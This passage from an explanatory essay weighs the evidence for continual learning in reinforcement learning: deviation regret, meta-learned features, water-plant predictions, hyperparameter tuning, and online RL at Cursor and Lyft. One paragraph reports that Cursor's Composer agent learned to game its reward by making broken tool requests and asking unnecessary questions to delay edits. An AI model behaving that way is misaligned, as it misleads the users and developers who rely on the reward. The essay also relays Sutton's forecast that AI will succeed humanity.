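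The town is far too big for the predictor in both cases. Learning helps only if each situation lasts long enough for the agent to use what it has learned there, which in this example means more than two steps. Sutton assumes something like this when he says that an agent needs an approximation tuned to the part of the world it is in. The agent also needs something to learn from, so Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to "measurable deployment", where an agent has limited resources but still receives a reward signal after release.

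Abel and colleagues treat every agent as searching through a set of simpler strategies, called a basis, and an agent stops learning if it settles on one of them for good. The learner in the town follows one fixed rule, "predict the last reading". It never settles if the basis contains only constant predictions, but it has settled from the start if the basis also includes that rule. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent has infinitely many possible bases, so whether the best agent ever stops learning depends partly on which basis we choose.

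Others doubt that the gap between agent and world will still matter as models grow. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who expect larger networks to converge on the same representation of reality. If they are right, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated worlds might cope with the real one without further learning.

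Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, argue that growth can't close the gap. They model the agent as a program running inside its world, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change color by simple rules. However large it grows, the agent takes up a finite part of a larger world, so there are always behaviors it can't produce. They then give it a goal called interactivity:

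interactivity = *K*(future) − *K*(future | past)

*K* is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's behavior, and in the second term that program can use the agent's past. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behavior is complex but its past makes that behavior predictable. Since nobody can compute *K* in general, Lewandowski and colleagues approximate interactivity as the prediction error of a frozen predictor minus that of one that keeps learning. They prove that an agent pursuing interactivity is suboptimal if it stops learning, whatever its size. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, while the more common nonlinear networks collapsed.

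Much of this result is built into the goal, because an agent whose predictor stops changing scores zero by definition. For agents that pursue ordinary reward, Lewandowski and colleagues only speculate that high interactivity indicates the capacity to learn rewarding behavior. The perfect checkers program is a counterexample to any simple extension of the result, because it is also a tiny part of a vast world and has nothing left to learn about checkers. So the argument that size never closes the gap is good, but it doesn't show that every reward-seeking agent must learn forever.

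### New foundations for continual learning

White comes closest to Sutton's philosophy in a 2025 *Reinforcement Learning Journal* paper with Elelimy, David Szepesvari and Bowling. They reject four foundations of traditional reinforcement learning and say that most of their arguments align with the big world hypothesis. Bowling and Elelimy are the only authors of a shorter version, in which they thank White for her insights.

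| Usual foundation | Problem for continual learning | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action | Researchers usually also assume that the agent can return to earlier states, which real life doesn't allow | A history process, where what happens next can depend on everything so far |
| A finished product, such as an optimal policy | A limited agent may be unable to store any policy that stays best | The agent's behavior as it learns |
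| Expected total reward as the measure of success | Estimating it requires restarting the world | Deviation regret |
| Test tasks divided into episodes | They suit agents that can stop learning | Environments without resets, most of which nobody has built yet |

Deviation regret measures how much an agent loses by not changing its policy in some particular way, φ:

ρ(φ) = (1/*T*) Σₜ ( E[*G*ₜ | change by φ, *h*ₜ₋₁] − E[*G*ₜ | no change, *h*ₜ₋₁] )

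*G*ₜ is the discounted reward over a set number of steps from time *t*, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the agent's actual history up to then, and the sum runs over the *T* steps of its life so far. Regret is the average, over those *T* steps, of how much more reward the agent could have expected by changing its policy from that step on. The change φ might be to follow one fixed policy. An agent whose regret shrinks to zero for every fixed policy, in every possible environment, would have to keep learning. But this standard is very demanding, and it leaves open how many real environments require continual learning.

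Deviation regret evaluates an agent from the situations it actually reaches. In an example from the paper, retold here with rooms, an agent starts in a room that gives a reward of 2 per step. A second room gives 1 per step, and each step spent moving between them gives −10. Suppose the agent has wandered into the second room and the discount γ is ½. Staying there is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, while going back is worth −10 + ½ × 4 = −8. The agent therefore has no regret for staying, although it would have received a discounted total of 4 if it had never left the first room. If γ were above 11/12, future rewards would count enough to make going back better.

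Elelimy and colleagues also tried deviation regret on a simulated swimmer that was never reset. They trained it ten times with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and every run had lost the ability to learn by about 20 million steps. They estimated how much reward earlier saved versions of each network would have collected from the same situations. Once an agent had failed, its best saved version would almost always have collected more. The measure thus detected the failure and showed that the network could represent a better policy. However, that policy was frozen, so the experiment doesn't show that the swimmer needed to keep learning.

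Elelimy and colleagues concede that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Suppose an agent's first move decides whether it spends its life playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chooses rock, or playing Go against a strong opponent. Two agents that choose differently will face different situations, so comparing their regret makes little sense. They accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected reward, even though in this case it would mostly measure whether an agent's first guess was lucky.

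### White and Sutton compared

| | Sutton | White |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the research | To understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, more intelligent beings | To bring reinforcement learning into the real world; in 2018, with nine co-authors, to make progress toward artificial general intelligence |
| Role of people | To contribute little directly to an agent's training, and to cooperate with AIs that may have their own goals | To make the higher-level decisions, with support from AI |
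| Language models | 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence | No known statement |
| Superhuman AI | Inevitable, and likely to gain power | No known statement |

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that AI, or people enhanced by it, will succeed humanity as it is now. He argued that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four steps but wanted people to give AIs good values first, as parents do with children. Sutton questioned whether there are universal values to teach, and suggested that people should try to make any change voluntary.

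White is not known to have commented on any of these four steps. Her idea of AI as support for human decisions seems to be in tension with succession, but it doesn't contradict Sutton's forecast, because she was describing how people should use AI and he was predicting what more capable systems will eventually do. Her closest comment is her 2025 remark about AI replacing scientists, which was also about how people use AI, in this case how scientists use it now.

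## Does the evidence favour agents that keep learning?

The evidence only partly favours agents that keep learning. Continual learners have beaten fixed systems where conditions drift and feedback keeps arriving. The case that broad ability requires continual changes to a model's weights is much weaker, because large language models now do long and varied work with fixed weights. White has co-written three studies that test parts of the argument, all using networks that are tiny compared with language models.

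### Learning new things without losing old ones

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, tried to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Their idea was to prepare a network's features in advance for the learning it would do later. They split the network in two: lower layers that turn an image into features, and upper layers that turn the features into an answer. Training then repeats three steps:

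1. Show the network a series of practice examples in order, one class at a time, and update only the upper layers after each.
2. Measure its error on examples from across the series, including the earliest classes.
3. Adjust the lower layers so that the same series of updates would have left a smaller error.

Ordinary pre-training looks for lower-layer weights θ and upper-layer weights *W* that make the error *L*(*W*, θ) small. Javed and White instead minimize *L*(*U*(*W*, θ, *S*)), where *U* carries out the updates for a practice series *S*. This measures the error after the network has kept learning, so features are penalized for any forgetting along the way.

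They tested the method on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After training on 963 characters, a network had to learn 50 unfamiliar ones in a single pass, from 15 images of each. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Preparation | Accuracy, one character after another | Accuracy, images shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then the whole network keeps learning | 5% | 54% | 49 points |
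| Ordinary training, then only the upper layers learn | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Javed and White's method, then only the upper layers learn | 65% | 75% | 10 points |

Shuffling makes the task easier because all 50 characters keep appearing during training, so the last column roughly measures how much performance is lost to forgetting. The new features reduced that loss by about four-fifths. They were also sparse, with 3.8% active for a typical image, compared with 38% after ordinary pre-training. An update for one character therefore changed little of what the network used for the others.

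But the lower layers stop learning before the test begins, so the method is still partly train-then-fix. The practice characters also resembled the test characters, and a less predictable change might require new features. Javed and White named learning the features while the agent is in use as the next step.

### Predictions at a working water plant

In *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), Janjua, Shah and colleagues, including both Whites, compared a continual learner with a frozen one on data from a drinking-water plant. Both systems learned general value functions, the long-range predictions that Martha White had described in her Waterloo talk. Each used readings from 185 sensors, with a running average of each sensor's past readings as a simple memory.

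In the easier test, the predictors trained on four days of data from November 2022 and were tested on the fifth. The frozen predictor did well, as expected after so little time. For a harder test, Janjua and colleagues trained two predictors on November 1–23, used the rest of the month to choose how fast the learner should adapt, and tested both on December 1–7. The predictions were for roughly 17 minutes ahead. Both predictors started far from the correct values. The learner soon got close to them and stayed close for the rest of the week, but the frozen predictor could not adjust.

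The researchers replayed recorded data in order, which is a fair substitute for a live test because predictions don't affect the plant. Neither predictor controlled anything, though, so the study doesn't show that a continual learner would run the plant better. The evidence from the harder test is a set of plots for two sensors, water temperature and filter pressure, over one week.

The frozen predictor was also not retrained during that week. Retraining it every night might have captured much of the benefit. Janjua and colleagues point to an earlier project on cooling buildings that updated its controller once a day, and argue that conditions at a water plant can change too much within a day for daily updates to be enough. This is plausible, but they did not test a predictor that was retrained daily.

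The learner's advantage may have another explanation. A plant can seem to change because its sensors don't show the causes, such as melting snow upstream or a fire in town that draws a lot of water. A predictor with a better memory might infer some of these causes from recent readings and adapt without changing its weights, much as a language model adapts to its context. But Janjua and colleagues found their running averages just as effective as recurrent networks, which learn what to remember, so better memory may not be easy to get.

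Every predictor in the study's results was pre-trained, because learning from scratch did significantly worse. The results therefore support training on stored data and then continuing to learn, which is also how RLCore's software works.

### Choosing settings with hindsight

An agent's designer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the weights. Researchers usually try many settings, run each one for the agent's whole life and report the best. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), including both Whites, object that this uses knowledge nobody would have at a real plant, where designers can't run the agent through its whole life before choosing its settings. They propose tuning the settings on only the first *k* percent of the agent's life, then keeping them fixed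 while the weights continue to change.

In one test, an agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. The agent runs for 10 million steps, but the designer can use only the first 100,000 for tuning. When tuned this way, DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned quickly, but then its performance collapsed. The short tuning period had led to settings that worked well early, including a learning rate ten times higher than the one chosen using the whole run.

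The published version, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025), explains why this had gone unnoticed. When the designer tuned the algorithms over the agent's whole life, they all succeeded equally well, so the usual test didn't show which ones suited continual learning. When tuning was limited to a fraction of that life, recent methods built for continual learning beat the standard ones.

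Which methods keep working depends heavily on the task. The 2024 version tested several additions to standard algorithms. One was layer normalization, which rescales the activity within each layer. Another was CReLU, a type of unit that keeps half of its outputs active so that fewer parts of the network go dormant. A third pulls the weights back toward their starting values.

| Task | What changes | What worked best | What did badly |
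|---|---|---|---|
| Catching objects | Entries in the observation swap places | Nearly all the additions | Layer normalization, under two of three ways of choosing settings |
| Balancing a pole | Nothing | Layer normalization | CReLU, under two of three ways of choosing settings |
| Collecting items | Which items bring a reward | Pulling weights toward their starting values | Layer normalization and CReLU |
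| Simulated four-legged robot | Walking becomes running | CReLU with weight normalization, another way of rescaling | Pulling weights toward their starting values |

One of the more dependable methods was PT-DQN, which pairs a fast-changing network with a slow one. The fast network adapts to the present and periodically resets, while the slow one gradually absorbs what the fast one learned. PT-DQN helped in all three tasks where Mesbahi and colleagues tried it. They didn't use it for the robot because it works only with algorithms that estimate the value of each action.

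These experiments compare learners with one another and include no frozen agent. The pole-balancing result is awkward for advocates of continual learning, because DQN's performance collapsed even though the task never changed. An agent that had found a good policy and stopped learning could have kept balancing the pole. Without hindsight, designers have to weigh the risk that the world will change against the risk that further learning will make the agent worse.

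Researchers don't yet have a general solution to this problem. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties they want a continual learner to have, including learning without being told when the task changes, staying within fixed limits on memory and computing power, and keeping skills that may be useful later. They know of no published test in which a single agent has all ten. They set this standard deliberately high, and they accept that an agent could learn continually without meeting all of it.

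### Learning from users

In their 2026 position paper, Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning if it still receives a reward after release and is too limited to find the best policy. They illustrate this with a simulation in which an agent has to swing a pendulum upright while friction builds up in the hinge. They compared the learner with copies of its policy saved every 30,000 steps and run without further learning. In the ordinary, frictionless version, the copies eventually did as well as the learner. With growing friction, they fell behind because they hadn't learned to push hard enough, and this happened across 30 runs. The experiment shows that the reasoning is sound in a world designed to need continual learning, but it can't show how common such worlds are.

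Their evidence from real products is more interesting. Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor's own account, explain how the company trains it on users' reactions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

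0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it makes a suggestion only if its estimated chance of success is at least 25%. The short update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours is important because the training method needs reactions to the current version, and data from older versions quickly becomes less useful.

Jackson and colleagues, like Behdin and colleagues, report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. That is a real improvement for anyone who dislikes interruptions, but it comes from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

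It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from continual learning. Cursor compared a new model with an old one and describes no control group, so other changes to the model, the editor or its users could have contributed. Even if training on users' reactions caused the whole gain, the model might have kept most of it for months without further updates. Cursor could have measured how quickly the gain faded by giving a frozen copy of the new model to some users, chosen at random.

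Lyft, the ride-hailing company, ran a better comparison. In 2021 it began matching drivers to passengers with an algorithm that learned from each match, and tested it by switching back and forth between matching policies. According to Behdin and colleagues, the new system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. The switching helps rule out other causes, such as a busy season, but comparing two whole systems doesn't separate the benefit of continued updates from that of a better algorithm.

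Frequent updates can also teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor has used a similar process for its coding agent, Composer, with a new version every five hours, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for developers. The agent's edits stayed in place 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages showing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid penalties by making broken requests to its software tools, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Behdin and colleagues answer safety concerns by noting that fixed policies can become unsafe as the world changes. They also limit their argument to rewards that people can trust, a condition that can be hard to meet, as Composer shows.

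Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning when the agent itself decides when to retrain, but they object that people usually make this decision. By that standard Cursor is a mixed example, because the company, not the model, runs the update cycle. Its approach still differs from that of most other language model providers. According to Jackson and colleagues, those providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release a new model only every few months.

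### Long tasks with fixed weights

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For the best models, that length was about an hour in early 2025 and has since grown to many hours. Developers normally keep a released model's weights fixed between updates, so these models' weights almost certainly didn't change while they did each task.

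Models have also produced new mathematics. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic check scores each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for later rounds. The system builds on its own results through the models' context, without changing their weights.

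These results are strong evidence against the claim that broad ability requires continual changes to a model's weights. A person who spends many hours on a piece of software learns things like how the code fits together and which fixes have failed. A model that completes the same task has to find and use much of the same information. It can keep that information in its context or in saved notes, so it can learn during the task without changing its weights.

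These results count against a claim that White is not known to have made. They don't count against learning from experience, because developers train leading language models partly by reinforcement learning, her field's main method, before release. The models' success does show how much a system can do after most of that learning has stopped.

METR's measure scores each task separately, so it wouldn't show whether a model learns on the job over months, for example by doing its hundredth task for a company better than its first. Even if models come to handle tasks that take a person a month, that would differ from spending a month in a job where the goals change and mistakes may take weeks to show up.

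The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues described earlier comes closest to a direct comparison. Records in the model's context produced most of the gain, and weight updates added little. This result favours fixed weights, but the experiment covered only short series of tasks. A water plant that takes one set of readings per second produces more than 31 million sets a year, far more than a language model can hold in its context. A model with fixed weights would have to rely on its notes to preserve whatever turned out to be important in that year of readings.
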